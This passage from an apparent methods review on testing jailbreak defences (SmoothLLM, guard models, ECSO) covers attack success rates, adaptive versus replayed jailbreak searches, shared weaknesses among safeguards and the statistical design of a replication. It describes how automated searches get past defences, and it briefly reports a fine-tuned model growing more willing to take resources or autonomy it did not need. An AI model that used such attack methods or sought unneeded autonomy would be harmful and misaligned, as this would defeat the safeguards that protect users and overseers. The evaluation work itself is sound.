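There are also signs that the two defences interact on GPT. The guardrails lowered the ASR by an average of 13.9 points with the advisor and by 0 without it (uncorrected p ≈ 0.04). One of the ten guardrails is a veto channel for the advisor, so some dependence would make sense.

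### Changing the attack

In those 16 arms, the attacker wrote new messages for each team. Lee and colleagues also replayed 149 recorded sessions with the same messages for every model, and the ranking reversed. Claude's ASR was 37.5% with new attacks and 8.7% in the replay, while GPT's was 23.7% with new attacks and 11.4% in the replay. The interaction is about 16 points (p ≈ 0.0002, treating the sessions as independent). The recorded sessions were a filtered selection, so the reversal may come from the selection as well as from the attacker no longer adapting. None of them came from the normal scenario with both defences on, so the replay can't confirm the guardrail result in the first row of the table.

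Alotaibi and Ahmed found a clearer interaction between defence and attack when they compared two automated searches for jailbreaks. One recombined fixed sentences around the request, and the other used a language model to rewrite the prompt. Against the undefended Vicuna model, the first search succeeded 74% of the time and the second 22%. Adding a guard model reduced these rates to 3% and 19%. The second search had fewer successes to prevent, which limited the possible drop in percentage points, but the guard also removed a much smaller share of them, 13% compared with 96% for the first.

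A search can also produce a false regression if it runs separately against each arm. On Alotaibi and Ahmed's second model, Llama 2 7B, the recombining search succeeded on 15% of requests without a defence and on 50% with a defence of SmoothLLM's type. The search with the defence ended with stronger attacks because it started from the best prompts found without the defence and kept improving them.

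They separated the two causes by running the same prompts with and without the defence:

| Model | Prompts from | Without the defence | With the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | Undefended search | 76% | 54% |
| Vicuna 7B | Defended search | 74% | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | Undefended search | 15% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | Defended search | 42% | 53% |

The prompts from the defended search worked on 42% of requests even without the defence, which accounts for most of the apparent regression. The remaining rise from 42% to 53% isn't statistically significant (23 flips to harmful and 12 to safe, p = 0.09), and with the other prompts the change was only two points. The defence's effect does depend on the model, with a difference between Vicuna and Llama 2 of 24 points on one set of prompts and 25 on the other (p < 0.005 for both). These figures come from one run of each search.

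### Whether two defences fail on the same requests

Stacking defences works best when they fail on different requests. In the control-room replay, 50 of the 149 sessions succeeded against at least one of four models, and none succeeded against all four. The models' failures overlapped slightly more than unrelated failures would, although Lee and colleagues describe them as nearly disjoint. Each model failed in only about 10% of sessions, so if the failures were unrelated, one would expect about 55 sessions to succeed against at least one model and almost certainly none against all four.

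Running the same model twice would also help, by showing how much its failures overlap between runs. If GPT failed in mostly different sessions the second time, a small overlap between GPT's failures and Claude's would be weak evidence that each model has its own particular weaknesses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this level for jailbreak defences. They ran the attack with 100 requests against each of seven safeguards, including the guard model and the SmoothLLM-type defence. For every pair of safeguards, they calculated the correlation between the two lists of successes and failures, which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They also ran the attack three times on the undefended Vicuna model and correlated those runs.

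The correlations between undefended runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. The correlation between two safeguards has to exceed this average before it suggests a shared weakness. Excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, the correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Only five pairs exceeded 0.620, by at most 0.026, while the undefended correlations differed from each other by up to 0.094. The safeguard correlations are therefore not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, though they would look like it without the undefended runs for comparison.

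Much of the agreement between those safeguards arises because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded without a defence, the average correlation between the safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

Variation between runs also affects their estimates of how well safeguards work together. They succeeded on 72% of requests when they attacked a stack of two text filters directly, but only 65% of requests succeeded against both filters when tested separately. They attribute gaps like this to interactions between the safeguards. But with a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.620 between runs, only about 67% of requests would succeed in both of two undefended runs. A seven-point gap would appear even without a defence, and requiring success in more separate runs would widen it.

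The results for harmless requests are better evidence of an interaction, because no attack search was involved. The full stack of seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. At least one safeguard refused 60 of these on its own, but the other 23 refusals appeared only when the safeguards were combined. The small variation in greedy decoding would not easily explain that many.

The Llama 2 results show that a single pair of undefended runs can be an unreliable measure of noise. The first two runs had a correlation of 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. A third run's correlations with the first two were only 0.237 and 0.171. This lowered the average to 0.304, and eight pairs of safeguards exceeded that. Only about 15 of the 100 requests succeeded in each run, so the drop from 0.504 to 0.171 amounts to roughly five requests,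 from about nine shared successes to about four.

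## Designing a replication that settles the question

A useful replication of the SmoothLLM run on Phi-4 needs more than the original 100 prompts, and extra arms that separate a fault in the judge or the software from a real effect. An exact repeat would reproduce any such fault, and 100 prompts would be too few to rule out a rise smaller than 14 points.

### Writing down the claim first

The replication tests whether SmoothLLM, with ten copies and 10% of the characters swapped, raises Phi-4's attack success rate on fluent single-turn jailbreaks. Because this claim covers one model, one defence, one kind of attack and one direction, it needs only one main test, and the result needs no correction for the other 29 cells in the audit.

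Preregistration means posting the plan on a public registry before collecting data. The plan should specify the prompts, the judge and its instructions, the statistical test, the number of answers and how to handle failed runs.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows why the rule for scoring failed runs matters. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that break a task into several model calls. One scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. On multiple-choice questions, ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were excluded. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the data could have reported either a drop or a gain.

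Gringras registered his hypotheses, scoring rules and statistical model in advance, but this didn't prevent mistakes. The questions he registered as a test of sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so he replaced them and kept the originals as a control. A configuration error also halved the planned output limit for the scaffolds. He published a log of nine departures from the plan, marking four as resolved, so readers can see which decisions came later and judge how much they matter.

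Registering a prediction also helps readers when the prediction fails. Zhang, Guan and colleagues studied ECSO, a defence for models that read images. It checks the model's answer for harm and can have the model write a new one from a caption of the image. ECSO looked much better when the test software gave it the plain request instead of the disguised one that the attacker sent. The team registered a prediction that the harm check caused this difference. Giving the plain request to that check alone changed the ASR by no more than 4 points, but giving it only to the rewriting step lowered the ASR by 18 and 26 points in the two cases where the full effect was large. Because the team had registered its first explanation, readers know that it arrived at the second after seeing the data.

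The plan also needs a stopping rule. If a team tests for a difference five times, at equal intervals during data collection, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. The simplest rule is to collect all the data and test once. A team that also wants to test halfway through can require p < 0.029 at both tests, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at about 5%.

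### Which prompts to run

Sampling new answers to the original 100 prompts tests whether the rise came from chance variation in the answers, while using new prompts tests whether it extends to other attacks of the same kind. The two results could differ, so the plan should analyse them separately and name one as the main result. For a claim about fluent jailbreaks in general, the main result has to be the one from the new prompts.

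Kaplan (2026) took this approach with a different kind of change in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured how their behaviour on unrelated questions changed. In a preliminary run, one model became about 18 points less likely to turn down resources or autonomy it didn't need. He had noticed this measure because it moved a lot, so he wrote new questions for the main experiment. The fall there was smaller, at 12 points, as one would expect after picking out a large result.

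The new prompts should also be reasonably varied. Kaplan asked each question in six paraphrases, and the similarity between them multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three. With a threefold increase, 420 jailbreaks built from a few templates would provide only about as much information as 140 unrelated ones.

Rerunning only the prompts that got worse can appear to confirm a regression that doesn't exist. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts produce harmful answers half the time, with or without the defence, and the other 60 never do. On average, ten prompts will be safe in the undefended run and harmful in the defended one. Rerunning the defended model on those ten would give about five harmful answers, compared with none in the saved undefended run. Nearly 40% of the time it would give six or more, which is enough for p ≈ 0.03 or lower. The undefended model would also give about five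 harmful answers if it were rerun on those ten prompts.

Rerunning both arms on those ten prompts removes that bias but leaves another. If a defence makes ten prompts worse and ten others better by the same amount, its average effect is zero. Retesting only the ten that got worse would show a large, real rise but miss the improvement on the others.

### Replaying the attack or searching again

The audit's prompts are fixed texts, and Pratap and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know which defence is in place. Replaying the same texts in every arm tests whether the defence changes how the model responds to a given attack. This is the right way to test for a side effect, because only the defence differs between the arms.

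Optimising the attack again for each arm instead measures how often an attacker who adapts to the defence would succeed, which matters more for deciding whether to rely on the defence. But a higher ASR in the defended arm could then come mostly from stronger prompts, as it did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test of Llama 2. A team that wants both measurements should give each search the same budget and a fresh start, repeat it with several random seeds, and test the prompts from every search in both arms.

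### Running the arms together

Each prompt should go through every arm, in random order, before the next prompt starts, so that any change in the model or the server affects all arms about equally. In an earlier comparison, Zhang, Guan and colleagues collected two versions of the same test on different days and found gaps of 33 to 60 points between them. When they collected both versions of four of these cases together, the gaps were 23 to 49 points. The effect was real, but part of its original size may have come from the timing.

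Running the model locally avoids updates by a provider, but scores can still vary between servers. Kaplan ran his models on rented servers, and the unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points from one server to another. The software should also record the exact prompt and model version for every answer. Gringras had to discard 2,000 records because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and another 66 because the stored prompt belonged to a different question.

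The experiment also needs a null run. Kaplan sampled each of 40 model versions and settings twice. On his main measure, the 95% interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Occasionally an experiment already includes a null run. ECSO does nothing when a prompt has no image, so Zhang, Guan and colleagues could treat its text-only arm as a second undefended run. In one such case the ASR was 69% without ECSO and 68% with it.

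A placebo defence measures the effect of adding anything at all, which a null run can't do. For a safety instruction, the placebo could be neutral text of the same length. As a placebo for an image-based defence, Zhang, Guan and colleagues attached an unrelated image to the undefended model's prompts. The ASR changed by between −4 and +6 points, and none of the differences were significant.

As a placebo, Kaplan fine-tuned models on correct medical advice, with the same number of examples and the same settings as the harmful fine-tune. After this training alone, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning switched off. These figures come from only 35 requests and weren't planned comparisons, but the drops are large. Without this control, Kaplan would have attributed the whole loss of refusals to the harmful advice.

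For SmoothLLM, the placebo runs the same code and makes the same number of calls, but it swaps no characters and picks one of the ten answers at random instead of by vote. If its attack success rate differs from the undefended model's by more than chance would explain, something in the code is causing the difference.

The opposite check is a positive control, an arm with a known effect that the experiment should detect. Kaplan varied the share of harmful advice in the training data. With reasoning off, his main measure fell by 5 points at 25% harmful advice, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. A check for jailbreaks that takes less work is to copy the undefended results and swap some refusals, equal to 5% of all answers, for answers that people have already labelled harmful. The judge and the analysis code should then report a rise of about five points in the rate of harmful answers. This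 tests only the scoring, but if the experiment misses a planted rise, a finding of no rise in the real data can't be trusted.

### Hiding the arm and reading the answers

The judge should receive every answer with the original prompt and a random label, in one shuffled batch. Otherwise it might see the noisy prompt in one arm and the clean prompt in the other, and could treat the same answer differently. Before judging, Gringras also removed traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the model. With SmoothLLM, a typo repeated in an answer could still reveal the arm. Asking a second person or model to guess the arm would test how well the blinding worked.

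Blinding doesn't help when the scoring code is wrong. In a side experiment, Gringras compared several commercial and open-source agent frameworks on multiple-choice questions, and two of them appeared to differ by 48 points. The scoring code took a single capital letter as the answer, so when a model began "I can determine that…", it recorded option I. One framework's answers averaged 765 characters while the other mostly gave single letters, so the bug mainly affected the first. Fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points, and he attributes the rest to formatting as well.

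Gringras had planned to check the robustness of his results by reanalysing the data in many ways. These checks didn't find the bug, because every version of the analysis started from the same wrong labels. He found it by reading the raw answers from both frameworks side by side. The main study was unaffected because its code accepted only letters that were valid options.

A replication should therefore reserve time for people to read the flipped pairs blind. With 420 prompts and a flip rate of 25%, that is 105 pairs. A random sample of unflipped pairs is also worth reading, in case the judge made the same mistake in both arms.

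### How many prompts

The sample size comes from the standard error of a paired difference, written here in terms of the flip rate:

```
standard error = √( (flip rate − change²) / n )
```

A two-sided test at the 5% level needs a measured change of at least 1.96 standard errors. Measured changes scatter around the true one, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, it must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

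```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (flip rate − change²) / change²
```

The formula uses proportions for changes and flip rates, so 3 points is 0.03. Detecting a 3-point drop in safety with 10% of prompts flipping requires n = 7.84 × 0.0991 / 0.0009, or about 860 prompts. Detecting a 7-point rise in ASR with 25% flipping requires about 390 prompts.

| True change | 10% of prompts flip | 25% flip | 40% flip |
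| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 860 | 2,170 | 3,480 |
| 5 points | 310 | 780 | 1,250 |
| 7 points | 150 | 390 | 630 |
| 14 points | impossible | 90 | 150 |

The exact McNemar test is slightly stricter than this approximation and needs about 7% more prompts in the two worked examples, for totals of about 930 and 420.

The audit's 100 prompts were about enough to detect a 14-point rise if a quarter of the prompts flipped. If the true rise is 7 points, 100 prompts would detect it only about 30% of the time. The largest result in a table tends to shrink on a rerun, so a replication sized to detect the published 14 points would probably be too small, and it is safer to size it for half that effect.

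Differences between very low failure rates take far more data to detect. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. It is therefore hard to conclude much from small rises in failure rate on the audit's four resistant models.

### What several answers per prompt save

More answers per prompt reduce the answer noise but not V, the variance across prompts of the defence's true effect. Null runs of both arms can separate the two, because the average of their flip rates estimates the combined answer noise:

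```
V = flip rate between arms − change² − average null flip rate

n = 7.84 × ( V + average null flip rate / K ) / change²
```

K is the number of answers per prompt in each arm. Suppose 25% of prompts flip between Phi-4's two arms, 15% flip in a null run of either arm, and the true rise is 7 points. The table counts one model call for each undefended answer and ten for each SmoothLLM answer.

| Answers per prompt in each arm | Prompts needed | Model calls |
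| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 390 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 270 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 180 | 19,400 |
| Unlimited | 150 | |

Five answers per prompt would cut the number of prompts by almost half but more than double the computation. If new prompts are easy to find, one answer to each is the more efficient design. If V is close to zero, ten answers per prompt cut the number of prompts by about 90% with no extra computation. For the 3-point drop with 10% flips, that means about 86 prompts instead of 860.

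V drops out for the original 100 prompts because the claim is only about them. With ASRs of 24% and 38%, five fresh answers per prompt in each arm would give the difference a standard error of at most 2.9 points, so a real 14-point rise would be easy to detect.

A better judge wouldn't reduce these numbers much, because random inconsistency in the scoring accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's main comparisons. A better judge could still reduce bias.

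### Showing that a regression is absent

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that there is no regression. Suppose that, on 100 prompts, adding the defence changes six responses from safe to harmful and four from harmful to safe. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.75, but the 95% interval for the change in ASR runs from −4 to +8 points, so the result is still consistent with a regression of about eight points.

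To test for absence, a team first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest regression it would still treat as none. It then calculates the 90% interval for the change in ASR. If the upper end is below the margin, the data rule out a regression of that size at the 5% level. The 90% interval is correct because only one end matters, and it leaves 5% on that side. If the defence really has no effect, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is:

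```
n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × flip rate / margin²
```

For a margin of 3 points and a flip rate of 10%, this gives about 690 prompts. If the defence actually raises the ASR by 1 point, the upper end of the interval is closer to the margin, so the test needs about 1,540 prompts.

Gringras chose a margin of 2 points in advance as the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. He tested both directions, so a large improvement would also have failed the test. ReAct lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points (p = 0.017 after correction), with a 90% interval of 0.3 to 1.2 points. The fall was statistically significant and within the margin, so it was probably real but too small to matter by his standard.

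Kaplan acknowledges that he calculated his equivalence bounds after the experiments. Such bounds still show how large an effect the data can't rule out, but the choice of what counts as a small effect is less convincing when made after seeing the results.

A pass applies only to what the team tested. ReAct passed on the average of four benchmarks, but on only three of them individually. Averages can also hide opposite effects on different models. Another of Gringras's scaffolds, which splits a question into parts for separate model calls, changed the average sycophancy score by 0.4 points, but on the same questions Claude Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points less safe and Llama 4 became 18.8 points safer. Kaplan found that effects can also depend on settings. Training on data that was 75% harmful changed Qwen's score by less than 3 points with reasoning on, but lowered it by 30 points with reasoning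 off. A margin for SmoothLLM on Phi-4 should be tested on Phi-4 alone, with the settings that people will use.

### The plan for SmoothLLM on Phi-4

The main comparison uses 420 new prompts, enough to detect a 7-point rise if a quarter of them flip. The team could use the first 50 or so as a pilot to check the flip rate before registering the final number of prompts, but should then leave them out of the main test.

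| Arm | Calls per prompt | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended, run twice | 2 | Baseline and null run |
| SmoothLLM code with no noise | 10 | Placebo (one answer at random) and effect of voting |
| SmoothLLM with 5% noise | 10 | Lower dose |
| SmoothLLM with 10% noise, run twice | 20 | The audit's setting and its null run |
| SmoothLLM with 20% noise | 10 | Higher dose |

The software should save the answer to every copy, so that the team can separate the effect of the vote from the effect of the noise. The main test compares the first undefended run with the first run at 10% noise. The team should correct the tests of the other arms for multiple comparisons, since each tests a separate claim about a mechanism.

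For the noise arms, the team should report the ASR at every noise level as well as any test for a trend, because a trend test doesn't show where the change happens. Gringras tested whether safety fell as scaffolds became more complex and found a highly significant trend, but the scores for the four levels were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, so nearly all of the fall came at the last level. A trend test could also miss a rise followed by a fall, which character noise might well produce.

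The team should collect five new answers to each of the original 100 prompts from the undefended model and five from SmoothLLM at 10% noise. It should use new code, to avoid repeating any faults in the audit's code, but also run the audit's code once on the same prompts so that it can find those faults. Gringras similarly asks for an independent team to replicate his own study with software built using a different model, because Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the work of building his test software and was also one of the six models tested.

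The replication takes about 28,000 calls to Phi-4. The audit's SmoothLLM arm took about 6,000 calls across six models, so the replication is feasible on similar equipment. If the defence has no effect and a quarter of the prompts flip, a test with 420 prompts has about a 90% chance of ruling out a 7-point rise. That is too few to rule out a 2-point rise, which would take about 3,900 prompts.

| Result | Most likely reading |
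| --- | --- |
| The two undefended runs differ significantly | Fault: something changed between the runs, and the other comparisons have to wait until someone finds it |
| The placebo has a higher ASR than the undefended model | Fault: the SmoothLLM code changes more than the noise and the vote |
| The audit's code shows a rise on the old prompts, but the new code doesn't | Fault in one of the two programs |
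| The judge reports a rise, but people who read the answers without knowing the arm don't find one | Fault in the judging |
| On the old prompts, fresh undefended answers come out near 38%, the same as SmoothLLM | Chance: the original undefended run had unusually few failures |
| On the old prompts, fresh SmoothLLM answers come out near 24%, the same as undefended | Chance: the original SmoothLLM run had unusually many failures |
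| The rise recurs on the old prompts, but the new prompts rule out a rise of 7 points | Real effect on some of the original prompts that doesn't extend to similar attacks |
| A vote over unaltered copies raises the ASR as much as the full defence does, and single noisy copies comply no more often than unaltered ones | Real effect of voting |
| Single noisy copies comply more often than unaltered ones, and more at 10% noise than at 5% | Real effect of the noise |
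| The interval for the new prompts includes both zero and 7 points | Undecided: the test needs more prompts |

The team should check for the faults first, because a fault can produce any of the later patterns. More than one reading can also be true. For example, the undefended ASR on the old prompts might be 30% and SmoothLLM's 36%. Chance would then explain a little over half of the original rise, leaving a smaller effect to explain.

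If the result is inconclusive, the team should either register a second stage with its own sample size or follow a rule in the original plan that states how many prompts to add and how to adjust the threshold. It should not keep adding prompts until p drops below 0.05.

### Reporting a small regression

Developers publish model cards, also called system cards, with new models. Gringras points out that the cards' scores for bias, truthfulness and similar properties come from direct calls to the model, so they may not apply once someone adds a scaffold. The same caution applies to adding a jailbreak defence.

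He proposes adding a scorecard that gives a separate safety rate for each benchmark and each way of deploying the model. It would also record whether the researchers preregistered the evaluation, hid the condition from the judge and checked the judge's labels. He says AI developers have not yet adopted it.

The scorecard would also include the "number needed to harm", which is 1 divided by the size of the change in the safety rate. A 7.3-point fall means about one more unsafe answer per 14 questions. This is easy to understand, but it can make a small and uncertain change look precise. ReAct's average fall of 0.8 points becomes one in 133, but the 95% interval for that fall, 0.2 to 1.2 points, runs from one in 500 to one in 83. If the interval includes zero, the number has no upper limit. The calculation also leaves out the direction of the change, so an improvement would get a number needed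 to harm too.

For a small regression, the change in percentage points with its interval is more useful. A card should also give the equivalence margin and the number of prompts, flips in each direction, and flips in a null run.
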